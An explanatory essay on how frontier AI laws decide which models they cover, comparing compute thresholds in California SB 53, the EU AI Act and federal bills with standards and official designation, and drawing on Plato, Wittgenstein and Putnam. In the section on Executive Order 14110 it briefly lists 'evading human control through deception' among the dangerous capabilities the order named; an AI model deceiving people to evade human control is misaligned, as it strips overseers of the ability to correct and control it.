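# Deciding which AI models a frontier law covers: exact criteria or official recognition

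## What a coverage threshold does and two ways to set one

Several governments have laws that apply only to the most capable artificial intelligence models. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, counts three American states (California, New York and Illinois) and the European Union, along with a draft bill in the US House of Representatives. The laws differ in detail but impose broadly similar duties on the developers they cover, such as assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. Most AI models fall outside these laws, so a company with a new model first needs to know whether the law covers that model and who decides.

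A law's coverage threshold is the test that determines whether its duties apply to a given model or developer. The test is often a number, but it can also be a list of considerations or an official's decision. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that nobody can enforce or comply with a rule about a category of products without some way to tell which products belong to it. If the test is unclear, cautious companies spend money complying with duties they do not have, while others break the law without meaning to and face penalties.

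### The models and how laws measure them

A foundation model is a large AI model that people can use for many purposes. *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for AI developers, defines it as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The model underneath a chatbot meets this definition, but a chess program does not, however well it plays. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for nearly the same thing.

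A frontier model, in ordinary usage, is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) lists seven that held the label in May 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The label is comparative, so a model can lose it without changing when a competitor releases something better. Individual laws define the term more narrowly, and some of their definitions are not comparative. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that meets this definition continues to meet it unless the legislature changes the threshold.

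Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers that need not be whole. One multiplication counts as one FLOP. Sexton compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Chip makers use a confusingly similar unit, FLOP per second, to measure a chip's speed rather than a total number of operations.

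The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example that assumes Nvidia's H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take about 6,400 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 20,000 chips would take about four months.

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways. One works from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The other works from the model, and for large language models it comes down to a rule of thumb:

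training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the chunks of text it trains on, often a short word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The European Commission gives the formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula uses the number of active parameters.

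Because the formula multiplies model size by training data, a small model can use more training compute than a larger one. One anonymous model in the Commission's guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Now take a hypothetical model near California's line. It has 4 × 10^11 active parameters (400 billion), and its developer trains it on 4.0 × 10^13 tokens (40 trillion):

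6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.0 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just below 10^26, so the model does not count as a frontier model under the law. If the developer had used 42 trillion tokens, five per cent more, the result would have been 1.008 × 10^26, just above the threshold. People using the two models probably could not tell them apart.

The compute estimate is also less precise than the threshold. For the EU's compute thresholds, the European Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. Thirty per cent of 9.6 × 10^25 is about 2.9 × 10^25, six times the difference in compute between the two versions of this model.

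### From compute to capability to risk

California's legislators were worried about an incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The number of operations used to train a model measures this risk only indirectly. Using it as a threshold relies on the assumptions that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more damage in the wrong hands or out of control.

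*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions built on nested proxies like these are especially likely to drift from their original purpose. The EU AI Act's own recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, call compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the European Commission describes it as an "imperfect proxy".

The two assumptions can fail separately. Compute is a poor guide to capability when one developer has much better data or training methods than another, because that developer gets a more capable model from the same number of operations. Capability is a poor guide to risk when a model is strong at tasks such as translating novels, which are of little use to anyone planning an attack. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as a reason to leave out a capable model, even though they might make it less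 risky. In its view the risk is still there, and the safeguards are part of how the developer manages it.

When the chain breaks, a law makes one of two errors. One is over-inclusion, which means covering models that do not pose the risk the law targets. The Commission's guidelines contain an example at a much lower threshold. They treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or certain kinds of images and video. Those two conditions alone would cover a model that was trained with 10^24 FLOP and only transcribes speech, because its output is text. The Commission excludes it through an exception for models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks.

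Under-inclusion means missing models that do pose the risk. Maldonado points to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The new model can inherit much of the stronger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. If the stronger model could help someone attack a power grid and the copy still can, a compute threshold may cover the stronger model but miss the copy. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings at the start of their law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

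Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely, and sometimes the choice between them depends on whether a law joins its criteria with "or" or "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two versions of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if it used more than 10^26 operations *or* used enough compute that one could expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second criterion was meant to catch efficient models that a compute threshold alone would miss. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. This would have protected developers of cheap models if compute became less expensive, but it dropped the test meant to catch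 efficient models.

### Stating the conditions or recognising the case

Road law has both kinds of test. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a definition by criteria, which means stating in advance the conditions for belonging to a category. Anyone with a working speedometer can apply it. Britain's test for dangerous driving is much closer to recognition, which means judging that a particular thing belongs to a category without a full statement of those conditions. Dangerous driving is, roughly, driving that falls far below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, in a way that such a driver would find obviously dangerous. There is no list of manoeuvres that qualify, so a court decides by looking at the fog, the traffic and what the driver did.

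The speed limit produces both of the errors described above. It catches the driver doing 75 on an empty, dry motorway and misses the one doing 60 in thick fog. The dangerous-driving offence tracks the actual danger better, but a driver in a borderline case finds out whether they committed it only when the court rules. It is also only partly recognition, because the court compares the driving with that of a competent and careful driver. Most real tests are mixed in this way, so it makes more sense to place them on a scale than to sort them into two categories. Current AI rules fall at four points on that scale.

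- **An exact number.** The State of California's SB 53 draws its line for foundation models at 10^26 operations.
- **A list of factors.** When the Commission considers an individual model under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of criteria such as the model's training data, its autonomy, its tools and its number of users.
- **Comparison with known examples.** The EU act also covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's text of the act defines as matching or exceeding those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
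- **Bare designation.** The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, has the director of the National Security Agency determine, through a classified process, when a model becomes a "covered frontier model" for a voluntary scheme of early government access.

Further down the list, developers can learn less from the public text, and more depends on the judgement of whoever applies it. A list of factors can still contain numbers. Under the EU AI Act's annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. But market impact is only one factor, and the annex does not set its weight relative to the others. With a comparison, the reference point moves. The European Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed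 level and that it expects the level to change as models improve. To apply that test, a developer has to look at other models as well as its own.

At the far end, outsiders have very little information about which models are covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the executive order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", which the classified process is supposed to assess. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) add that the order does not specify which factors will count or how much of them the public will see. Four months after the order, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not released its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covers.

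The scale sorts tests rather than whole laws, so the EU act appears on it twice. One is a numerical test under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

### Sharp edges, stated edges and who applies them

Arguments about these tests often conflate three separate questions: whether the category has a sharp boundary, whether the law states one, and who applies the test.

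Whether a category has a sharp boundary is an empirical question. Capability does not seem to have one, at least not near any given number of operations. The models with 40 and 42 trillion training tokens are close together on a continuum, and nothing changes in a model when its training passes 10^26 operations.

The law can still draw a sharp line. Children grow up gradually, yet countries set a voting age of 18 without claiming that people change suddenly at that age. So the lack of a natural boundary at 10^26 is, by itself, a weak objection to SB 53. A stronger objection would show that the line is in a bad place, or that another kind of test would make fewer mistakes.

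A category can also have a precise boundary that the public text leaves out. Under the White House order, officials are to determine a "threshold" by benchmarking, and they may well settle on an exact score. If they do, the threshold will be precise but classified, and a developer could fairly complain that it is secret, but not that it is vague. Publishing the score would resolve that complaint, though publication would not make a vague threshold precise.

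Who applies the test is a separate choice from the other two. A legislature could give developers a loose standard and trust them to judge their own models, or it could give an agency an exact number and have the agency do all the measuring. Where laws now use a number, the developer applies it first. Under the EU act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 line, or of learning that it will, and it reports its own estimate. Even an exact line requires judgement, because someone has to decide which computations count towards the total and how to estimate them.

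California's legislators had this in mind when they provided for a yearly review of SB 53's definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider, including whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Outsiders who can't verify this have to trust the developer's calculations.

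## The case for exact criteria written in advance

A company plans a large training run months before anyone can say what the finished model will be able to do. While planning, it needs to know whether a law will require it to assess the model, publish a report and keep records. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training lets the company work this out at that stage, because it has already chosen the size of the model and the amount of data. An inspector with access to the company's records can redo the calculation later and should get roughly the same result.

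Misjudging whether a law applies can be expensive. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison from June 2026, puts the maximum for repeat violations at $3 million in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If it passed, a developer that wrongly thought it wasn't covered and failed to publish a required report for 30 days could owe $30 million.

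*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, treats a compute threshold as a filter that only has to pick out the models that deserve further scrutiny. A tax office can likewise audit every company above a certain turnover without accusing them all of fraud. The article argues that compute suits this purpose because it is objective, developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Training runs above the threshold are also so expensive that the filter leaves out small companies, universities and individual researchers.

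The case for exact criteria is strongest when the duties are light. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, the basic transparency report needs seven items, including the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Companies that train frontier models already have most of this information, so covering a harmless model by mistake adds little burden. The case weakens as the duties get heavier. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model altogether, but passing the compute threshold would not be enough. The Secretary would first have to find that the particular model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

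### Rules, standards and how often a case comes up

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which set an exact test, such as a speed limit, and standards, which set a looser one, such as Britain's test for dangerous driving. The best-known analysis of the choice between them is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard. Kaplow argues that the main difference is when someone works out in detail what the law requires. Lawmakers who write a rule do this before anyone acts, whereas a standard leaves it to a court or agency to do afterwards, for the case in front of it.

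A rule therefore tends to cost more to write, and a standard more to apply, both for officials and for the people who must pay for advice on what it allows. Lawmakers write the test once but people apply it many times, so the more often similar cases come up, the better a rule looks. The number of decisions at which the two cost the same is

(rule's writing cost − standard's writing cost) ÷ (standard's cost per decision − rule's cost per decision)

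Suppose, for illustration, that a good rule costs $2 million to write and $10,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $100,000 to apply. Their total costs are equal at 20 decisions ($1.8 million ÷ $90,000), and the standard is cheaper below that number.

This seems to count against a rule for frontier models, because there are few of them. Sexton's list in May 2026 had seven. With seven decisions, the standard in the example would cost $900,000 and the rule $2.07 million.

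But seven is probably an undercount. A developer has to apply the test to each training run it plans, including runs it later abandons or scales down. Companies below the threshold also have to apply the test to find out that they are below it. And lawmakers can reuse an existing definition, as New York and Illinois have done with California's threshold, so the work of drafting it is spread over several laws.

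The size of the possible harm matters more than any of these sums. California's legislators worried about damage on the scale of a billion dollars. A one-in-a-thousand chance of such a loss is an expected loss of $1 million, half the cost of writing the rule in the example. A government facing risks on that scale can afford either to draft a rule carefully or to have experts examine every plausible model, so saving on administration is a poor reason to prefer one over the other.

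The remaining considerations are how many mistakes each test makes and when the developer learns whether the law covers its model. Kaplow's analysis supports rules on timing. People are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is before they act, whereas a standard may get its detailed content only afterward. This matters a good deal when the harm is irreversible, because a later ruling that the developer should have assessed its model can't undo a disaster.

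The small number of models makes official recognition better at avoiding mistakes. Officials who need to review only a dozen models a year can examine each one closely, while a formula cannot take account of anything its drafters left out. Kaplow would reply that a rule can be precise without being simple, because drafters can add as many exact conditions as they like. American drafters have tried this several times.

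### Two abandoned definitions

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two definitions of "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The first required a model to be trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without labels from people), to have at least tens of billions of parameters, and to be useful in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model.

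This describes the danger well but is hard to apply. A developer would need to know how much effort still counts as an easy modification and how well a model must do a task for its performance to count as high. The order imposed reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, so some would have had to answer these questions about a model that did not exist yet.

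The order therefore told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for the reporting duties. Until then, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences, such as DNA. A company could check a planned run against those figures in an afternoon. The second figure also illustrates Kaplow's point about precision. The drafters addressed a specific worry about biology by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for one kind of data, without making the rule any vaguer. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025.

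Both the May 2024 and final versions of California's SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. The May version also covered models below the threshold if they were expected to match a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version covered models above the threshold only if their training also cost more than a set amount.

The May test could have widened coverage considerably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that nine months of algorithmic progress improves a model as much as doubling its training compute. Three years at that pace is four doublings, or a factor of 16, so a model trained in 2027 with 6.25 × 10^24 operations would perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26. The May text would have covered the 2027 model, which a compute threshold alone would miss.

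The wider coverage made the rule less exact. The clause depended on what someone could "reasonably" expect, judged by the benchmarks "commonly" used for leading models, so the rule contained a standard. Developers also had to compare their models with 2024 models of a size that few companies, if any, had trained that year.

The final version's floor of $100 million would have changed nothing at first, because any run above 10^26 operations cost more than that, but it would have started to matter as computing became cheaper. On the European Commission's assumptions about the H100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. A run just over the compute threshold therefore costs about $112 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour, and the bill covers the model, but at $1.50 an hour the same run costs about $84 million and the model falls outside the bill.

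The $100 million figure was also less exact than it looks, because developers were to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as they "reasonably assessed" it. A state agency could have changed the compute figure starting in 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the dollar figure.

### The current texts

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. The new law defines a frontier model by compute alone, with no performance clause or minimum cost. Its definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has started to train such a model and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, so a company can tell whether it is covered before its training run passes that threshold. The law places more duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their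 affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the state's technology department. This last change gave developers more certainty because a regulator can no longer change the criteria, but it also makes badly chosen criteria harder to correct.

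New York and Illinois have followed California closely. The Future of Privacy Forum found in June 2026 that New York's RAISE Act, amended in March, and Illinois SB 315 also set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations. As in California, revenue matters only for the "large" tier. The Illinois bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in June, but by October Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, counted it among the state laws that a federal act might override.

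The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is meant to use the same line. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, promised developers "clear rules of the road" in a statement reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and it was still there in early September.

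The bill grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Both versions use the same compute threshold, but they cover different companies because they place a revenue condition differently. The June draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. The July bill moved that condition to the "large" tier, alongside a spending test. A start-up with wealthy investors and almost no sales that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been outside the June draft. Under the July bill, it would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents.

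The three state laws and the federal bill use the same number, so a developer that operates across the country can do one calculation for all of them. This is an advantage over four separately worded standards, which four sets of officials might interpret differently. But the shared number is weak evidence that 10^26 is the right one, because the figure was already in the 2023 order as a placeholder and each later text closely resembles an earlier one.

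In October 2026, *Politico* published a federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had drafted and was circulating in Congress. Hashim criticizes its lack of licensing for auditors, the difficulty of blocking a dangerous model, and the override of state laws, but not its choice of which models to cover. One of these criticisms still bears on the case for exact text, because the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and with state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. The more a statute fixes, the more any improvement depends on the legislature finding time to amend it. Anthropic has since said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

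### Early, simple and checkable

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations on the law's definitions, the first by 1 January 2027, and names three qualities to aim for in defining coverage. People should be able to tell whether the law will cover them before they start training or deploying a model. Working this out should be simple, and parties other than the developer should be able to verify the answer.

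Compute does best on the first of these because a developer can estimate it before training starts by multiplying parameters by tokens, whereas some capabilities show up only in the finished model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 training operations. Someone who had seen only the smaller versions would have had little reason to expect the jump.

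Some researchers doubt that such jumps are real. They argue that a test which gives no credit for nearly correct answers will show a sudden leap even when the model has been improving steadily. The article replies that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since people want to know how often a self-driving car crashes. That is a fair reply, but if the underlying improvement is steady, a developer with a better measure might forecast at least some dangerous capabilities before training, and compute would lose part of its advantage.

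Early warning also makes avoidance easier. The developer in the earlier example, whose planned 42 trillion training tokens would take its model just over the line, can use 40 trillion instead and escape the law while giving up very little. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* mentions Goodhart's law in this context, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim at it. A vague standard offers no exact stopping point, although it might lead a cautious company to hold back much more than anyone wanted. Most developers would gain little by avoiding duties as light as SB 53's, but they would have a much stronger reason to stay under the line if a law could delay a release by months.

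Compute is also simple to apply as a criterion, but only once the law defines what to count. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and published estimates usually include only the final run of pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from broad data. In one sentence, SB 53 specifies that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, also count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for these later stages. The usual method puts the model below the threshold, but the total under SB 53 is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. A company that copied the number from its own technical report could wrongly conclude that the law doesn't cover its model.

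The main weakness of a compute threshold is that outsiders can't easily check it. The calculation is simple, but it requires parameter and token counts or chip records, which a company can keep private. The revenue test for the "large" tier is easier to check, at least for a company that publishes audited accounts. A capability test can be easier too, because if the law named a public benchmark and a score, any researcher with access to a released model could run the test without the developer's help. A legislature that cared most about verification by outsiders might therefore choose a different exact criterion from one that cared most about early warning.

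The statute addresses accuracy separately, before the three qualities, by requiring the department to make sure that the definition of a frontier model "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This requirement can conflict with the three qualities. A law that covered the five most capable models at any time would follow the frontier closely, but a developer could not know during training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors released. The legislature seems to have expected some tension, since it asks for earlier and simpler determinations only "if possible".

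### When the exact text is wrong

A typo can also change which models an exact rule covers. In the text of the FRONTIER Act on Trahan's website, dated the day before the bill's introduction, the threshold appears as "10✖26" instead of 10^26. Read literally, that is 260 operations, which training practically any model would exceed.

Read literally, the definition would cover every foundation model in commercial use. The other conditions would still exclude a chess program, but a small company with a modest language model would have the basic duties of a frontier developer, including transparency reports and incident reports. The heavier duties would still apply only to companies with large budgets.

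Nobody intended this, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan prints the figure properly, as 10²⁶. Congress can correct the bill at any stage, later printings may already have done so, and American courts are generally willing to read past an obvious drafting slip when the intended meaning is clear. The same text contains a second slip that is harder to spot. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power set out in "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered and there is no subsection (l). L is the twelfth letter of the alphabet and the definition of a frontier model is number 12, so an earlier draft probably used letters. A hurried reader could easily mistake the letter for the numeral 1 and turn to the definition of acceptable risk mitigation instead.

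The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a different mistake in its analysis of SB 53. The analysis gives SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, which measures speed. Reaching that speed would take about 100 billion H100 chips running at their peak, so a law with this wording would cover no one. The mistake is in the background notes and has no legal force, but one wrong symbol or two extra words can make the same threshold cover nearly every foundation model or none.

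A misprint in a rule affects everyone the rule applies to, while a misjudgement under a standard usually affects one developer at a time. But a misprint in a public statute is easy to find. Any reader can do the multiplication, see that 260 is wrong, and write to the committee. If an official misjudges a model in a classified process, few people outside it could notice.

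## How philosophers and courts explain recognising a kind without defining it

If officials designate frontier models without a published definition and can't say what a frontier model is, how do they know when they have found one? Philosophers have argued over this problem since Plato, and judges have had to decide cases in spite of it. The thinkers who shaped the argument never discussed frontier models, so applying their ideas here means extending them.

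### The demand for a definition

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer. The labourer had killed a servant, and the father tied him up and left him in a ditch, where he died of cold and hunger. Euthyphro is certain that the prosecution is pious. Socrates, who is himself charged with impiety, asks him what piety is. Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer even if that person is his father. Socrates objects that this is only an example. He wants to know what makes all pious acts pious, so that he has "a standard to which I may look" when judging particular acts.

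Socrates also explains why a standard would help. People can settle a disagreement about a number by calculating and one about weight by using scales, but they have no such procedure for disagreements about justice and end up as enemies. The modern argument for compute thresholds is similar, in that a calculation replaces the quarrel about which models are dangerous.

Plato takes the demand further in *Meno*. Meno asks whether virtue can be taught, and Socrates says he can't answer because he doesn't know what virtue is, just as someone who knew nothing about Meno couldn't know whether he was rich or handsome. When Meno lists separate virtues for men, women, children and slaves, Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm. There are many kinds of bee, he says, but they are all alike in being bees, and he wants Meno to describe what all virtues have in common.

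In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach objected to two claims, which he called the Socratic fallacy. Wolfsdorf (2020) quotes them in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*. One is that you can't know you are applying a word correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it. The other is that examples are no use for finding out what the word means. Geach replied that "we know heaps of things" without being able to define our terms, and that a set of examples is sometimes more useful than a definition.

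Geach set a condition that people who quote his reply tend to leave out. The parties to a discussion have to start by agreeing on either clear examples or a criterion. If they agree on examples, they can look for a criterion that fits them. If they agree on neither, they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word. Arguments about frontier models meet this condition fairly easily, since few people in the field would have denied in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were frontier models. There is less agreement about which models are dangerous, and the laws are ultimately about danger.

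Scholars still dispute whether Socrates committed the fallacy. In another dialogue he accepts that soldiers who hold their position are brave, then asks what they have in common with other brave people, which looks like a sensible use of examples. Some of his defenders conclude that he wanted definitions only for doubtful cases, or as a mark of expertise. On their reading, an ordinary person can know that some acts are brave, but only someone with a definition can judge bravery in general. Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates did hold the stronger view, and points to a passage in which an imaginary critic abuses Socrates for praising speeches as beautiful when he can't say what beauty is.

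*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* defends the demand for a definition. For Plato, knowing something involved being able to give an account of it, so it was fair to ask for a definition from anyone who claimed to know. Most people don't use the word "know" this way today, but the standard suits officials well. An engineer can be right that a model is at the frontier without being able to explain why. If an official uses the same hunch to impose duties on a company, the company needs reasons it can check and contest.

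### Likenesses that overlap

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the most famous account of how a word can work without a definition. In sections 66 to 71, Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common and tells the reader to look at actual games before answering. Many games have winners, but a child throwing a ball against a wall wins nothing. Patience has no opponent, and roulette depends on luck rather than the skill that chess needs. Looking at games this way reveals "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing" (quoted in *Games and Family Resemblances*, 2009). Wittgenstein compares this to the way build, features and eye colour recur among members of a family, and to a thread whose strength comes from many short fibres, none of which runs the whole length.

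Wittgenstein thought that anyone can draw a boundary around a concept for a special purpose. Someone might define a pace as exactly 75 centimetres, for example, but people could use the word "pace" perfectly well before that. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is a boundary of this kind. It can serve the law's purpose without showing what people already meant by "frontier model".

One remark in these sections is especially relevant to law. Someone asks a friend to teach the children a game, and the friend teaches them to gamble with dice. The first person can truthfully say they didn't mean that sort of game, even though it hadn't occurred to them to exclude dice. Legislators are often in this position when a new kind of model appears.

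McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, thinks that philosophers should drop the idea, although he does not dispute that various similarities are all that unite games. One objection is to the metaphor. People belong to a family because of descent, adoption or marriage, so a stranger who looks like them is not a relative. Another is that anything resembles anything else in some respect, so someone has to say which resemblances count. A third is that failing to find a definition doesn't prove that none exists. The philosopher Bernard Suits later proposed that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which covers a surprising number of Wittgenstein's examples.

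In *Family Resemblances* (1975), the psychologists Rosch and Mervis tested whether ordinary categories have this overlapping structure. They used six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. From each they took 20 items, which other people had earlier rated from very typical to very untypical. The vehicles ranged from car, truck and bus to skates, wheelbarrow and elevator. Four hundred students each listed the attributes of six items, with a minute and a half per item, so 20 students described each item.

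Each attribute was given one point for every item in the category that had it. If 14 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, each of those 14 got 14 points for "has wheels". An item's family resemblance score was the sum of the points for all its attributes. The ranking by this score closely matched the ranking by typicality, with correlations ranging from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons (1 would be a perfect match). Four of the categories had only one attribute that all 20 items shared, and the other two had none. Even the shared attributes were little help as definitions, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread.

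Because those results were correlations, they could not show what makes an item seem typical. Rosch and Mervis therefore invented categories of letter strings and controlled how many letters each string shared with the others. People learned and identified the strings with more overlap faster, and rated them as better examples. This is decent evidence that overlap itself helps make an item seem typical, at least for letter strings.

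The experiments also help explain why people keep expecting definitions to work. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks of cars and buses will feel sure that all vehicles have many features in common. Legislators could easily make the same mistake with AI. The best-known frontier models come from rich companies, use enormous amounts of compute and answer questions on almost any subject. A definition built from those features would fit every model its drafters had in mind but might miss an efficient frontier model from a small laboratory.

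Typicality is also a poor guide to danger. On the weapons list, which is ordered by the earlier typicality ratings, rocket comes 15th and poison 16th, below whip, ice pick and fists. The raters were asked how well each item fitted their idea of a weapon, not how dangerous it was. If officials pick out frontier models by how closely they resemble the famous ones, they may get the category right and still miss the models that could do most harm.

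### Kinds with something underneath

Family resemblance depends on features that people can observe. Around 1970, the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam independently reached similar views about another way to pick out a kind, in which people point to samples of it and leave its real nature for scientists to discover.

Suppose someone points at a glass and says "this is water". Putnam's 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* argues that the word then applies to anything that is the same liquid as most of what people around the speaker call water. Whether two liquids are the same depends on their important physical properties, which may take centuries to work out. Nobody knew in 1750 that water was H2O, but the word already referred to H2O. Putnam imagines a distant planet whose lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes exactly like water. An English speaker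 who went there in 1750 would have called it water and been wrong.

Kripke drew a related distinction between using a description to pick something out and using it to give a word's meaning. "The yellow metal in this ring" may tell you which metal someone means, but being yellow doesn't make it gold. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, is also yellow and shiny, but it isn't gold because it has a different structure.

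Putnam thinks people can refer to a kind even if, like most people, they can't identify it themselves. He admits he can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because other speakers can identify them. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. People who wear gold rings, sell them or test the metal all use the word "gold", and the wearers and sellers rely on the testers when in doubt.

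Official designation resembles this in that most people can talk about frontier models without knowing how to identify one, and Executive Order 14409 would have the National Security Agency do the testing. The comparison seems limited, though, because an expert who tests gold reports a fact that doesn't depend on the test, so a second expert can repeat the test and show that the first was mistaken.

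Frontier status has no structure of this kind behind it, because it depends partly on what other developers have built. A leading model from 2024 was at the frontier then, but an exact copy of it in 2027 probably isn't. Two identical lumps of metal, by contrast, are either both gold or both something else, whatever the date. Examining a model's insides therefore can't settle whether it is a frontier model.

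The comparison with gold works better for a specific capability, such as finding and exploiting serious flaws in software. Given the same tools and the same target, the 2027 copy can do whatever the original could, and experts who disagree can rerun the test. But a capability is more like a symptom than a chemical structure, because two models could have the same skill for different internal reasons. Putnam allows for such cases. Some diseases, unlike tuberculosis, turn out to have no single underlying cause and are only a set of symptoms that occur together. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have the same texture but different compositions.

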